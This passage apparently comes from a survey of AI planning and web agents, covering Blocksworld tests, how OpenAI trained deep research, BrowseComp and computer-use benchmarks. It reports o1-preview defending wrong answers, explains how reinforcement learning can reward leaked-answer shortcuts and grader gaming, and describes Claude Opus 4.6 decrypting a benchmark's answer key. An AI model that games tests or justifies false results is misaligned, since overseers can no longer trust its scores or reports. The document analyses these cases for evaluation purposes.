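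In one of their printed examples, six blocks start in a single tower, from bottom to top a, c, e, f, b and d. The model wrote a 22-action plan whose fourth action puts b on c, although e and f are still on top of c. The plan is invalid from that action on, even though the remaining actions read like a sensible way to build the goal.

The researchers also made 100 small puzzles impossible by adding a goal that conflicted with the others. o1-preview recognised 27% of them as impossible and wrote a full plan, which was necessarily wrong, for 54%. For the remaining 19%, it gave an empty plan without saying that the puzzle had no solution. When random strings replaced the words in the puzzles, it recognised 16% of the impossible ones and wrongly called 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible. GPT-4 had made both kinds of mistake on WebArena.

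Sometimes o1-preview defended its wrong answers. It claimed to have solved one impossible puzzle because a goal condition had been true earlier in the plan, though not at the end. A person overseeing such a model can't treat a fluent justification as evidence that the plan works.

Another objection was that o1-preview cost $42.12 per 100 puzzles, compared with $0.65 for GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model. Fast Downward, a free planning program, solved all 600 small puzzles in every version, taking about a quarter of a second for each. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that o1 was a large improvement but that its gains were "not general or robust". That was a fair summary of o1-preview, though later models soon did much better.

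### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Tests show that newer language models can solve planning puzzles, contrary to earlier claims. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) compared language models with Scorpion Maidu, a winner of the 2023 International Planning Competition. They wrote 360 new problems in eight domains, including Blocksworld, parcel transport and lift control. Some of the Blocksworld problems had hundreds of blocks. Each model had one attempt per problem and no tools, while Scorpion Maidu had 30 minutes per problem. Software checked every plan. They later extended the comparison to models from 2026.

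| System | Solved, ordinary words | Solved, random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planning program) | 234 | 234 |

Corrêa and colleagues think training for reasoning probably explains the jump from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) supports this with its own block puzzles. GPT-4.1, prompted to reason step by step, solved 92% of the ordinary puzzles but only 18% of the disguised ones. Reasoning models generally did better on both. When QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, solved a disguised puzzle, it typically wrote 15,000 to 20,000 tokens (pieces of words) of reasoning first.

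There is some evidence that models recognise the disguised problems, which could let them rely on memory. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found signs that a Google model recognised from earlier exposure that a list of unordered facts described towers of blocks. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently recognised four of their eight domains behind the random strings, and never the other four. But with the disguise, it solved only seven fewer problems in the domains it recognised and seven fewer in those it did not. Recognition therefore can't account for most of its success.

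The language models compare less well with planning software than the totals suggest. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on problems whose solutions repeat a simple pattern, and solved all 45 about collecting spanners to tighten nuts. It solved only 16 problems about coordinating planetary rovers, while Scorpion Maidu solved 31. The planning programs ran on a single processor core and typically finished in seconds, while the language models needed large clusters of specialised chips and far more energy. The test also gave no credit for recognising an impossible problem, which had been one of o1-preview's clearest weaknesses.

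Some of the new plans are extremely long, including a valid 1,729-step plan that GPT-5 produced for a lift delivering passengers to their floors. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) points out that length alone is a poor guide to difficulty. A short Blocksworld plan may be harder than a long plan that repeats one easy routine, because it may require working out how one subgoal interferes with another. Still, completing 1,729 steps without an invalid action requires accurately tracking what has changed, which o1-preview had often failed to do within 40 steps.

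LeCun has not changed his mind. At a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), he said that almost no current agentic systems could predict the outcome of their actions, and that acting without such predictions might be dangerous. The puzzle results don't refute this claim, because the instructions for each puzzle include the exact effect of every action.

### From block puzzles to websites

Valmeekam and colleagues write that in PlanBench's problems the planner "already knows all relevant facts about the world" and which actions are possible, so it only has to reason about them. A web agent has to discover most of this as it goes. The agent that planned to use a "Publication Year" filter on Amazon had a reasonable plan, but the site had no such filter, and reasoning more carefully from the same wrong facts would not have helped.

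TravelPlanner is closer to what a web agent does. It gives a model a large collection of flights, hotels and restaurants and asks for an itinerary of three to seven days. Valmeekam and colleagues mention a parallel study in which o1 did poorly on it. But even TravelPlanner supplies the information. An agent on the live web has to find the flights, judge whether the prices are current and notice when a page has left something out.

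Checking plans is also much harder on the web. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* shows that o1 does better when a program tests each proposed plan and accepts only valid ones. This works because the rules of Blocksworld are complete. Nobody has complete rules for an unfamiliar website, so a checker can't establish in advance that a sequence of clicks will buy the right book and nothing else. Impossible tasks are also harder to recognize on the web. A program can prove that a block puzzle has no solution, but an agent that fails to find a phone number may just have missed the page it was on.

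Like browsing, the puzzles require a model to keep track of many dependent steps without losing sight of the goal. An agent that can't do this when it has all the facts is unlikely to manage it while also looking for them. A model that solves the puzzles has this skill, but it may still choose poor search queries, trust unreliable pages or fail to recover from a wrong click. To teach those skills, OpenAI trained a reasoning model on browsing tasks and released it in 2025 as a product called deep research.

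## 2025: training a model to research the web

OpenAI launched deep research in ChatGPT on 2 February 2025, about seven months after Reuters reported on the Strawberry project. A user asks for a report, answers a few clarifying questions, and waits 5 to 30 minutes while the model browses. According to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), the model could combine hundreds of online sources and do in tens of minutes what would take a person many hours. It learned by attempting research tasks and receiving scores for the results, whereas WebGPT had learned to browse mainly by imitating people.

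### Why the team started with browsing

In a talk OpenAI (2025) posted in March, two of the developers, Isa Fulford and Edward Sun, said the project began about a year earlier. OpenAI was then training reasoning models mostly on maths, science and coding problems, and the team wondered if the same method would work on tasks closer to most people's jobs. They wanted to train on such tasks directly instead of hoping that skill at maths would carry over.

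Inference by Sequoia's *How OpenAI Built its Groundbreaking Deep Research Product ft. Isa Fulford*, an AI-drafted summary of another talk, gives two reasons for choosing browsing. Online research is part of many jobs, and a "read-only" agent raises fewer safety problems than one that can take actions. A read-only agent can still encounter hostile instructions on a page or gather private details about someone, and OpenAI tested deep research for both risks.

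OpenAI also hoped that deep research would lead towards AI that makes scientific discoveries. Fulford argued that a model must be able to synthesise existing research before it can add to it, just as a scientist must be able to write a literature review. But a model could write good reviews and still discover nothing, and she said elsewhere that deep research was not yet making new discoveries.

The team's first demo only prompted existing models. Josh Tobin, who joined the project later, explains the case for training in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*. At his startup, he had built agents in which a person fixed the order of the steps and a language model made decisions at some of them. This made prototypes quick to build, but they failed in real use because nobody could foresee every situation. The models also made poor decisions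 because nobody had trained them for those specific tasks.

Deep research has no such script. OpenAI trained it end to end, on the whole task from question to finished answer. Tobin still recommends ordinary code for strict rules, such as keeping an agent out of a certain database.

### Tools, tasks and grading

OpenAI started from an early version of o3, a more advanced reasoning model than o1, and gave it a browser and a Python tool. The model could use the browser to search, click links, scroll and read files. It could also run Python programs to do calculations, analyse data and draw graphs, but those programs could not access the internet. The model alternated between reasoning and using a tool, as ReAct agents do.

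According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), some training tasks had a known correct answer, while others were open-ended and came with a rubric listing the criteria for a good response. A model graded each response against the answer or the rubric, using a chain of thought.

Sun gave an example of a task with a known answer. The model had to name a paper from EMNLP, a conference on language processing, published between 2018 and 2023. Its first two authors worked at Google Research, the third at New York University, and the last at both Google Research and Brown University. To find it, the model might write a program to collect the papers from those years, extract the authors' names, and then look up where each author worked at the time.

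Finding the title takes a lot of searching, but the grader only has to compare it with the correct one. A request to recommend a commuter bicycle is harder to grade. The rubric might include whether the report covers price, weight and reliability, and the score would then depend on the grader's judgement.

### How one score trains a whole attempt

OpenAI said it used the same reinforcement learning methods as for o1, but did not publish the algorithm. The standard approach, called a policy gradient, works as follows.

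Let τ be a trajectory, the whole sequence of observations, reasoning and actions in one attempt, and let R(τ) be its score. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to raise the expected score J(θ) = E[R(τ)]. The direction in which to change them is:

∇J(θ) = E[Σₜ (R(τ) − b) × ∇log π(zₜ, aₜ | hₜ)]

Here π is the agent's policy, and the last factor, as in STaR's formula, is the change that would make a step more likely. R(τ) − b determines the size of that change and whether it is reversed. The baseline b is often the average score of several attempts at the same question. Subtracting it makes the updates less erratic without changing their average direction. The formula requires no knowledge of how websites work, because changing θ changes only what the model does on them.

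Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a question and two are right. The average score is 2/8 = 0.25, so each right attempt gets 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 and each wrong one gets 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. Every step in an attempt gets that attempt's number, even steps that didn't help.

Now suppose all eight attempts began by opening the same misleading page. Two went back, searched again and found the right answer, while the other six based their answers on it.

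| Step | Attempts containing it | Total credit |
|---|---|---|
| Open the misleading page | 8 | 2 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 = 0 |
| Go back and search again | 2 | 2 × 0.75 = +1.5 |
| Answer from the misleading page | 6 | −6 × 0.25 = −1.5 |

The update makes the model more likely to go back and less likely to answer from the misleading page, without anyone having to write a rule about backtracking or label the page as misleading. OpenAI reports that deep research learned to backtrack through training, and this is a plausible account of how. It works only if the model already backtracks occasionally, since training can't reinforce an action that never occurs.

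If all eight attempts are right, or all eight are wrong, every attempt gets zero and the model learns nothing from the question, so the tasks have to be hard but not impossible. Tobin said that making high-quality datasets was an important but less visible reason for the project's success.

### Shortcuts earn the same credit

The formula has no term for how the model reached its answer. Suppose seven of the eight attempts did proper research and only one of those seven succeeded. The eighth found a page that listed the question and its answer. The eighth attempt gets +0.75, and the seven research attempts together get 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 = −0.75. The update makes looking for leaked answers more likely and research less likely overall.

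The model could take shortcuts other than finding a leaked answer. It could guess from memory instead of doing the research, or answer first and then look for a page to cite. On a rubric task, it could learn what kind of writing the grader scores highly, as WebGPT could with its choice of quotations. WebGPT's researchers had also worried that a model might plant evidence. Deep research's browser wasn't built for editing pages, which rules out the most direct way to do that.

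Tobin says "you get what you optimize for" is probably the number one lesson of machine learning. He meant it as an argument for training on the outcome that users want. It is also a warning, because a score usually measures only part of that outcome. Developers can block leaks and penalise tricks only after they notice them.

### An open system with published details

*SFR-DeepResearch* (Nguyen, Pandit and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system from Salesforce in far more detail. The researchers began with three open reasoning models and gave them a search tool, a page reader and a Python tool. The page reader removed all links, so the model could find new pages only by searching. The researchers kept the tools basic because they thought tools that made finding information too easy would not challenge the model enough in training.

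The researchers generated their own training questions and made them progressively harder, until OpenAI's deep research got less than 65% right. A language model scored each short answer 1 if it matched the reference answer and 0 if it didn't. For long reports, it scored qualities such as factual accuracy, writing and citations, and ranked the reports in each group against one another.

The researchers calculated the credit for each step as:

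A = (r − mean) / (std × T)

Here r is the attempt's score, the mean and standard deviation (std) are those of its group's scores, and T is the number of steps in the attempt. If two of eight attempts are correct, the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each step of a correct 10-step attempt then gets 0.75 / (0.433 × 10) ≈ +0.173, and each step of a wrong 50-step attempt gets about −0.012.

Without the division by T, a wrong 50-step attempt would count five times as much in the update as a wrong 10-step attempt. When Nguyen and colleagues left the division out, their smallest model used its tools more and more while its scores fell, and it eventually repeated identical tool calls. They think long attempts dominated the training. That explanation seems incomplete, because giving more weight to failed attempts should make the steps in them less likely. But dividing by length did help in their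 tests.

They also sometimes saved an attempt partway through and started a new group of attempts from that point. This gave the model more practice at the late stages of long tasks, which it might otherwise rarely reach.

Their results separate the effect of training from that of the harness, which is rarely possible. QwQ-32B scored 58.0% on FRAMES, a set of questions that require several documents. Changing how the harness presented earlier steps raised the score to 68.0%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 72.0%. On this test, the harness change contributed more than twice as much as the training, but the split could differ with another model or a weaker starting harness.

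### Results and uses at launch

OpenAI reported that deep research scored 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of over 3,000 expert-level questions in more than 100 subjects. The earlier o1 had scored 9.1%, but deep research had a browser and Python, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. GPT-5 had beaten deep research's record by August 2025, scoring 35.2%, and the best of several models tested in May 2026 scored 54.8%.

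GAIA is a public set of questions that require browsing, reasoning and other tools, at three levels of difficulty. Deep research averaged 67.4% in single attempts, compared with 63.6% for the previous best system, and scored 47.6% at the hardest level. When OpenAI ran it 64 times per question and took the consensus answer, the average rose to 72.6%. OpenAI says in a footnote that GAIA's answers had leaked widely online and that it blocked several websites to keep the test fair, though blocking websites only covers leaks that have been found.

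OpenAI also asked experts to judge the model on tasks from their own fields. It did worse on tasks with a higher estimated economic value, and that value predicted its failures better than the number of hours a person would need. Tasks that take people a long time, such as reading many similar pages, are not necessarily difficult for a model.

People used deep research for market research, literature reviews, shopping and travel. Fulford was most surprised by how many used it for coding, often to find the latest documentation for a software package. Doctors told the team they had used it to look for clinical trials for patients. Fulford said that if someone asked deep research to look into 50 things, it might cover only 10, because it could take in only a limited amount of text.

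The system card also reports a test of social bias, in which deep research gave the right answer 95% of the time when the question made that answer clear. When the right answer was "unknown", it scored only 63%, because it often picked an answer anyway. o1-preview had a similar problem with impossible block puzzles. A research tool that guesses when it should say it doesn't know is risky, because users usually ask about things they can't easily judge themselves.

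### BrowseComp: hard to find, easy to check

Members of the deep research team also helped create BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions that became a standard test for research agents. As *LakeQA* (2026) describes, the question writers worked backwards. They started with a fact and added conditions until it was the only answer that fitted. They then checked that:

- up to five simple searches did not reveal the answer;
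- existing models failed to answer the question;
- another person could not find the answer within ten minutes, or else they added more conditions.

*Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) specifies that the models included ChatGPT, with and without browsing, and an early version of deep research.

Sun's question about the conference paper has the same form. Someone who already has the title can check the year, the conference and four authors' employers in a few minutes. Finding the title from those conditions may mean going through years of conference papers, because ordinary search engines can't filter by the third author's employer. The benchmark is therefore quick to grade even though its questions are hard. But a question writer who starts from one answer may not notice that another also fits, and an agent that found the other answer would get no credit.

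BrowseComp tests only part of what deep research does. Real users often ask vague questions, want a judgement as well as a fact, and don't know whether an answer exists.

### Searching or remembering

An agent could also answer BrowseComp questions from memory, since the facts are old enough to appear in training data. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested this by removing the tools. Without them, MiniMax M2.5, an open Chinese model, got 44.5% of the questions right at least once in four attempts, compared with about 73% with tools. DeepSeek V4 Pro's score rose from 20.4% without tools to about 70% with them, so it depended much more on search.

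Those figures overstate how many questions the models can reliably answer, because four attempts allow more lucky guesses than one. If at least one of four attempts succeeds on 44.5% of questions, the average success rate for a single attempt could be as low as 14%.

The researchers then let the models search a stored library of pages from which they had removed every document that supported the right answer. The models' average score fell to 6.2%, compared with 26.1% without search. *LiveBrowseComp* treats this as evidence that agents use the web mainly to confirm their guesses, and argues that a good agent would keep a plausible answer when it found no support. That last point is debatable, because a careful researcher who finds no evidence for a hunch may be right to abandon it, even if the hunch was correct.

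The search records are stronger evidence. More than half of the queries were based on something that first appeared in the models' own reasoning rather than in a retrieved page. When a search returned supporting evidence, the models used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

To keep models from answering from memory, the researchers wrote 335 new questions, each depending on an obscure fact from the previous 90 days. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. The table gives average scores with tools for six of the 11 models tested.

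| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp |
|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3% | 41.4% |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% |

People found the two sets about equally hard. They had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up, and solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones. This suggests that the models' scores dropped mostly because they could no longer rely on memory. But the people and the models used different tools, and very recent pages may be harder to find through the models' search service. Most of the models still did better than the people on recent facts, so they were clearly doing some searching.

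### Research agents in late 2026

BrowseComp no longer leaves much room for improvement. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, scored 83.73% with a single agent and 86.57% with several agents working together. Anthropic corrected both scores after improved checks flagged three more answers that the single agent reached in unintended ways, and 11 that the group did. It then blocked the leaks and reran those 11 questions, and the agents still got eight right. The corrections changed each score by only about a quarter of a point, so these particular leaks don't explain the high scores.

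According to OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), the model also identified the test it was taking and decrypted the answers. Grading based only on answers would have marked these correct, whether or not training had rewarded anything similar.

*HyperBrowseComp* (Aji, Ramadhan and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test with 423 questions in 13 languages. Nearly two thirds require something other than text, such as a video, a map or a scanned book. One German question begins with a YouTube video about a truck-driving game. The agent has to find the moment the presenter says the game has modelled a pavement wrongly, locate the real street, and notice a bank a few metres back. It then has to find which business had the second-highest operating profit in that bank's pay report for 2010.

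The researchers tested seven models without internet access and removed 77 questions that they answered too easily. They then tested five models from Google and OpenAI with browsing. Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, answering 31.68% of the questions correctly, and no model using its own company's search reached 57.68%.

The search tool made a large difference to scores, so rankings on this test partly reflect which tool each model used. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 19.15% to 26.71% when OpenAI's built-in search was replaced with an outside service called Exa, while Gemini 3.7 Flash's fell from 31.68% to 22.22%. The agents with these search tools were also limited to 25 steps, which may be too few for some questions.

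Agents that score low on such a test may still do about as well as people. On a sample of 30 questions, native speakers got 15 right, taking a median of 55 minutes per question, and Gemini 3.7 Flash got 13. Their correct answers overlapped on only eight questions, which suggests that a person and an agent working together could do better than either alone.

Finding facts is only the first part of many research tasks. In *The Hard Part Comes After Search*, Gill, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) gave agents 110 tasks that end in a finished document, spreadsheet or slide deck. One task was to make a presentation on the history of video games for 12- and 13-year-olds, with a reliable source for each of five sections, bullet points that match the source, and a credited image. The best agent completed fewer than 3% of the tasks in full, though its partial scores ranged from about 35% to 70%.

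The 3% is a harsh measure because an agent fails the video game task if it misses any one of 22 checks. The automatic checks also make mistakes, and agreed with an expert on 82% of a sample. Even if each check wrongly rejected only 5% of good work, and did so independently of the others, a flawless presentation would fail at least one of the 22 about two times in three. But Gill and colleagues found that many of the partly successful documents were unusable, so the partial scores are too generous. The agents failed more often on steps that involved layout, images or staying faithful to a source.

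### Wrong and invented citations

A research report especially needs to be faithful to its sources, because readers check its claims mainly through its citations. OpenAI promised in its announcement that every report would be "fully documented, with clear citations", but also warned that the model could invent facts, mistake rumours for authoritative information, and format citations incorrectly.

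A citation can fail because the page does not exist or does not support the claim. The page may also support the claim but be wrong, as when WebGPT found a website claiming that wishes come true. A program can detect most missing pages, but someone has to read a real page to see whether it supports the claim.

Training on known answers does little to prevent any of this, because a correct title earns full marks whatever the model cites, so developers have to score the citations separately. Fulford told Sequoia Capital that during training her team tried to make sure citations were correct, but that the model could still make mistakes or rely on a poor source. Nguyen and colleagues included citation quality in their score for reports, although the grader was a language model and could mistake a plausible reference for a correct one.

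The model's habit of searching from its own guesses adds to the problem. If an agent has already guessed an answer, it may look for a page that seems to agree and cite that, so the reader learns little from the citation about where the answer came from. The sidebar that users could watch during the research doesn't fully solve this, because it showed a second model's summaries of the chain of thought.

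Since February 2026, OpenAI has let users restrict searches to trusted sites, follow the research as it happens and interrupt it with new instructions. Opening every source in a long report could still take up much of the time the tool saved, so most readers will check only a few claims. The report's tone is a poor guide to which claims to check, because OpenAI found that the model often failed to convey uncertainty.

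## 2025 to 2026: agents that act on websites

Deep research could read the web but couldn't buy, book or post anything. OpenAI had released a separate agent, Operator, for those tasks about ten days earlier, in January 2025. Operator was a computer-using agent, meaning it worked from screenshots and controlled a mouse and keyboard. Such agents have since moved from test versions into ordinary browsers, but the best one in a demanding 2026 test finished only about a fifth of the tasks.

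### From screenshot to click

*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) is a benchmark of long everyday and professional computer tasks. In one task, a user wants to reserve the Deluxe Suite at Le Meurice, a Paris hotel, on a simulated travel site called TravelHub. As is usual for computer-using agents, the model receives a screenshot of the page and chooses an action, such as clicking at a certain position or typing "Le Meurice". The harness performs the action and takes another screenshot, and the loop repeats. The agent stops when it reaches the form for personal details, which the user will fill in.

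Some models can send several actions per turn. This cut the turns Claude Opus 4.8 needed per task from about 190 to 103, and the model completed slightly more tasks. But a model chooses the whole batch from one screenshot, so it can't see the result of one action before choosing the next.

Many web agents read the structure of a page instead of, or along with, a screenshot. A browser can supply this structure as an accessibility tree, a text outline of links, buttons and fields that is also used by screen readers for blind people. The agent can then choose a button by its label rather than its position.

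*WEB$HELL* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared agents given different views of a web page. Agents that received only cleaned-up text were good at gathering facts but worse at navigating sites, because the cleaning often removes buttons and forms. Agents that received accessibility trees were better at navigating but worse at gathering facts, because these outlines of the page are long and cluttered. An agent with both views completed 74.0% of 100 navigation tasks, compared with an average of 54.7% for the browser agents. It also took in about seven times as much text per call, partly because it repeatedly read the same page in both forms to check one against the other.

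The researchers' own interface turns each page into labelled objects. A dropdown menu, for example, becomes one object that records its options and their purpose, such as "clothing size". The researchers report that their interface beat the alternatives on all six benchmarks they tried, at similar or lower cost.

### Where the agent hands over

Sometimes the product forces the agent to stop. According to Kazlauskas (2026) in *Agentic Capability Report*, the documentation for Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, says that a separate classifier reviews actions before they run and that the agent waits for the user before making a purchase. At a login page, the agent can give up control while the user types the password.

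An agent can also stop because it judges that something is wrong. In another OSWorld 2.0 task, an agent filled in nine questionnaires for a student visa application, then stopped before signing because the applicant's bank certificate showed $12,000 and the programme cost $18,000. The simulated user sent a new certificate, but the agent asked again because the new one had the same account number and deposit date as the old one and came from a hidden folder. Weaker agents submitted incomplete applications without asking, and a rule that covers only payments and logins would not have stopped them.

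### From a remote browser to the user's own

In October 2024, Anthropic released a test version of computer use for developers, which let Claude operate a desktop from screenshots. OpenAI's Operator ran in a browser on OpenAI's computers and asked the user to take over for logins and payment details. In July 2025, OpenAI combined Operator with deep research in ChatGPT agent, which could research a purchase and then start making it.

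OpenAI's web browser, Atlas, followed in October 2025, with an agent that could work in tabs where the user was already signed in. Google added a similar feature called auto browse to Chrome in January 2026, so Chrome users no longer had to change browsers to get an agent. In August 2026, Kazlauskas compared 45 browsing tools, including Claude for Chrome and Amazon's Nova Act. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* names Muse, Dots and Claude Duet as other consumer products.

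Moving agents into the user's own browser saves a lot of typing but removes a checkpoint. An agent in a remote browser has to stop when a shop requires a password, but one in a tab where the user has already signed in can continue, and nobody may have to check its work until the payment page.

### A pop-up and three ways of planning

Suppose the hotel agent writes a full plan before it starts: search for Le Meurice, open its page, choose the Deluxe Suite, and stop at the form. On the results page, a pop-up appears with the offer "Save $88 and travel tonight". The agent can't open the hotel's page until it closes the pop-up, and the plan has no step for that. Zhang and colleagues use pop-ups as their example of how a plan made in advance becomes obsolete.

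| Way of planning | What happens at the pop-up | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full plan first | The agent tries to open the hotel's page, and the click fails | Later steps assume that earlier ones worked |
| Step by step | The agent sees the pop-up in the next screenshot and closes it | It may follow the offer and lose track of Paris |
| Search over actions | The agent compares closing the pop-up, reloading the page and following the offer | It needs many more model calls, and some actions can't be tried safely |

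Reacting step by step is the cheapest way past this obstacle. Search is more useful when the obvious action fails. From a page *s*, the tree-search agent of Zhang and colleagues explores the action *a* with the highest value of:

Q(s, a) + 5 × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the average score of what followed the action in earlier tries, and P is the share of its confidence that the model gave to the action. N(s) is the number of tries from this page, and N(s, a) is the number of those that used this action.

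Suppose the agent has tried closing the pop-up three times, with an average score of 0.5, and reloading the page once, with a score of 0.4. It gave 60% of its confidence to closing and 40% to reloading. Closing is worth 0.5 + 5 × 0.6 × 2/4 = 2.0, and reloading is worth 0.4 + 5 × 0.4 × 2/2 = 2.4. The agent explores reloading next, even though reloading scored lower, because it has tried reloading less often.

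The agent also uses its confidence to estimate its own ignorance, which it calculates as 1 minus the average confidence across its candidate actions. This estimate can be misleading. If the agent is 90% confident in closing the pop-up and 10% confident in following the offer, the average is 50%, so its estimated ignorance is also 50%, even though it has a clear and sensible preference.

In the actual OSWorld 2.0 task, the pop-up keeps moving. By the time an agent has located the close button and clicked, the button has moved. A better plan wouldn't help, because the agent already knows the right next step. This problem affects agents that click on screen positions. An agent that works from the page's structure can tell the browser to press the close button wherever it is.

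### Does the form of the plan matter?

In *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (May 2026), Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues tested whether the way a plan is written affects how well an agent carries it out. They first ran an agent without a separate planner on 381 WebArena tasks, with five models and five attempts per model. They kept the 158 tasks that the agent failed in all 25 attempts.

One of these hard tasks was to buy something to relieve teeth grinding during sleep. For each task, one model saw the instruction and the first page and wrote a plan, which then stayed fixed. The same model or another one followed the plan for up to 30 actions. The plan could be a numbered list of subgoals, a checklist of requirements, pseudocode (a rough computer program) or a prose narrative. For comparison, a single agent wrote a new numbered list at every step.

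The researchers split the success rate into two parts. The achievement rate is the share of tasks that an agent solved at least once in five attempts, and consistency is how often it succeeded on those tasks. If an agent solves only one of three tasks, and solves it in two of five attempts, its achievement rate is 33.3% and its consistency is 40%. Multiplying the two gives the overall success rate, 13.3%.

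The table multiplies the two published figures for each setup in which one model did both the planning and the clicking.

| Model | New list at every step | Fixed list | Fixed checklist | Fixed pseudocode | Fixed narrative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.1% | 2.1% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 3.8% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL 72B | 2.8% | 2.1% | 3.8% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.7% | 3.0% | 4.4% | 3.5% | 5.5% |

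Zambrano and colleagues emphasise that fixed plans were more consistent. In the records, they found that agents that replanned at every step often went in circles, lost track of their progress or marked subtasks as finished too early. But the ordinary fixed list never had a higher success rate than replanning. Only the less common formats did, and the best format depended on the model.

The highest achievement rate, 10.7%, came from GPT-4.1-mini writing lists for Gemini to follow. That pairing's consistency was only 47%, so its success rate was 5.0%, slightly below Gemini's own rate with narrative plans.

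Across all the planning setups, agents solved 45 of the 158 hard tasks at least once. The researchers credit planning for all 45, because agents without a planner had always failed them. That claim is too strong, since some of the tasks may just have needed more tries. The planning setups together made up to 195 attempts at each task, compared with 25 without a planner. A task with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 22% chance of being solved at least once in 25 attempts, and about an 86% chance in 195.

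The models were also small and fairly old. Each table entry is based on 790 attempts, so one percentage point is only about eight successes. WebArena's sites mostly change only when the agent changes them, so they suit a fixed plan better than a live travel site would.

### Scores on live websites

By early 2025, developers were reporting success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager, a set of tasks on 15 live websites. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, checked how hard these tasks were with a deliberately simple program that made one Google query, opened a result and looked for the answer there. The program solved 51% of a sample of 100 tasks, so a high score didn't require much skill at using websites.

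Xue and colleagues then built Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 popular sites, leaving out sites that block bots. They found that 47% of the older Mind2Web tasks they checked no longer worked or had outdated solutions. On a sample of the new tasks, the simple program solved 22% overall and about 3% of the hard ones, which took a person at least 11 steps.

*An Illusion of Progress?* tested six agents, starting each at the right website and telling it not to use Google. People judged every attempt. Operator did best, completing 61% of the tasks. Only Operator and Anthropic's computer use with Claude 3.7 beat SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024. The doubt in the paper's title was fair for most agents at the time, but these two had made real progress.

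*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) later ran 12 models on the same benchmark, and the best result was 42.3%, from GPT-5 in SeeAct's harness. That doesn't show that GPT-5 is worse than Operator, because Operator had its own harness. The harness also affected the cost. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 36.7% with SeeAct for $246, and completed ten more tasks with another harness, Browser-Use, scoring 40.0% for $1,577.

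Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) made the tasks harder in *CAP* by spreading them over several live sites. To choose a laptop, for example, an agent might filter by price at one shop, compare stock at two others, look for repeated complaints in the reviews, and watch video reviews. The average task involves seven complex actions, such as setting a date range, and four details the agent has to read from images, charts or the state of the page.

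Manus, a commercial agent, fully completed 8.0% of the 198 tasks, the most of any agent tested. Twelve computer science students, given an hour per task, completed 10.0%. An attempt counted only if it passed every check, and the students usually failed by missing a single requirement, so Manus's low score is weak evidence that agents are worse than people. On partial scores, Comet, a browser from Perplexity, beat the students by 48% to 35%.

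Agents failed every time they had to read a value from a chart or table, and scored only 11% on selecting a range of dates, which most hotel bookings require. Xu and colleagues tested the commercial products in November and December 2025, so newer versions may do better. Several of the researchers worked or interned at FellouAI, whose browser came second on full completion, with 7.0%.

### OSWorld 2.0 and the last missing check

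OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks that use desktop programs as well as copies of websites for email, banking and team chat. A typical task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes in the original OSWorld. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on a revised version of the original but completed only 20.6% of the new tasks.

Software runs an average of about 27 checks on the final result of each task. An agent fully completes a task only if it passes every check, while the partial score gives credit for each check passed. If the checks counted equally, an agent that passed 26 of 27 on every task would have a partial score of 96% and a full-completion score of zero.

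The last column below divides the cost of an attempt by the completion rate.

| Agent | Completed in full | Partial score | Cost per attempt | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72.40 | $351 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $33.60 | $185 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $25.50 | $196 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2.40 | $52 |

MiniMax M3's low price is less of an advantage when someone has to work out which of about 22 attempts succeeded. The two Opus models differ by less than three tasks.

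OpenAI later reported 72.6% for its newer GPT-6 Astra, but that is a partial score and can't be compared with the 20.6%. The closest match is Opus 4.8's 54.8%, though even that comparison needs care because the tools can differ. For instance, *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) lets its agent type commands as well as click, while most of the official results rely on clicking and typing in the visible programs.

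Long tasks were especially hard. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take a person under 45 minutes, but no model in this comparison completed any that take over 163 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person less than half an hour, 44% were also hard for agents, often because of moving items or visual details, and only 11% were easy.

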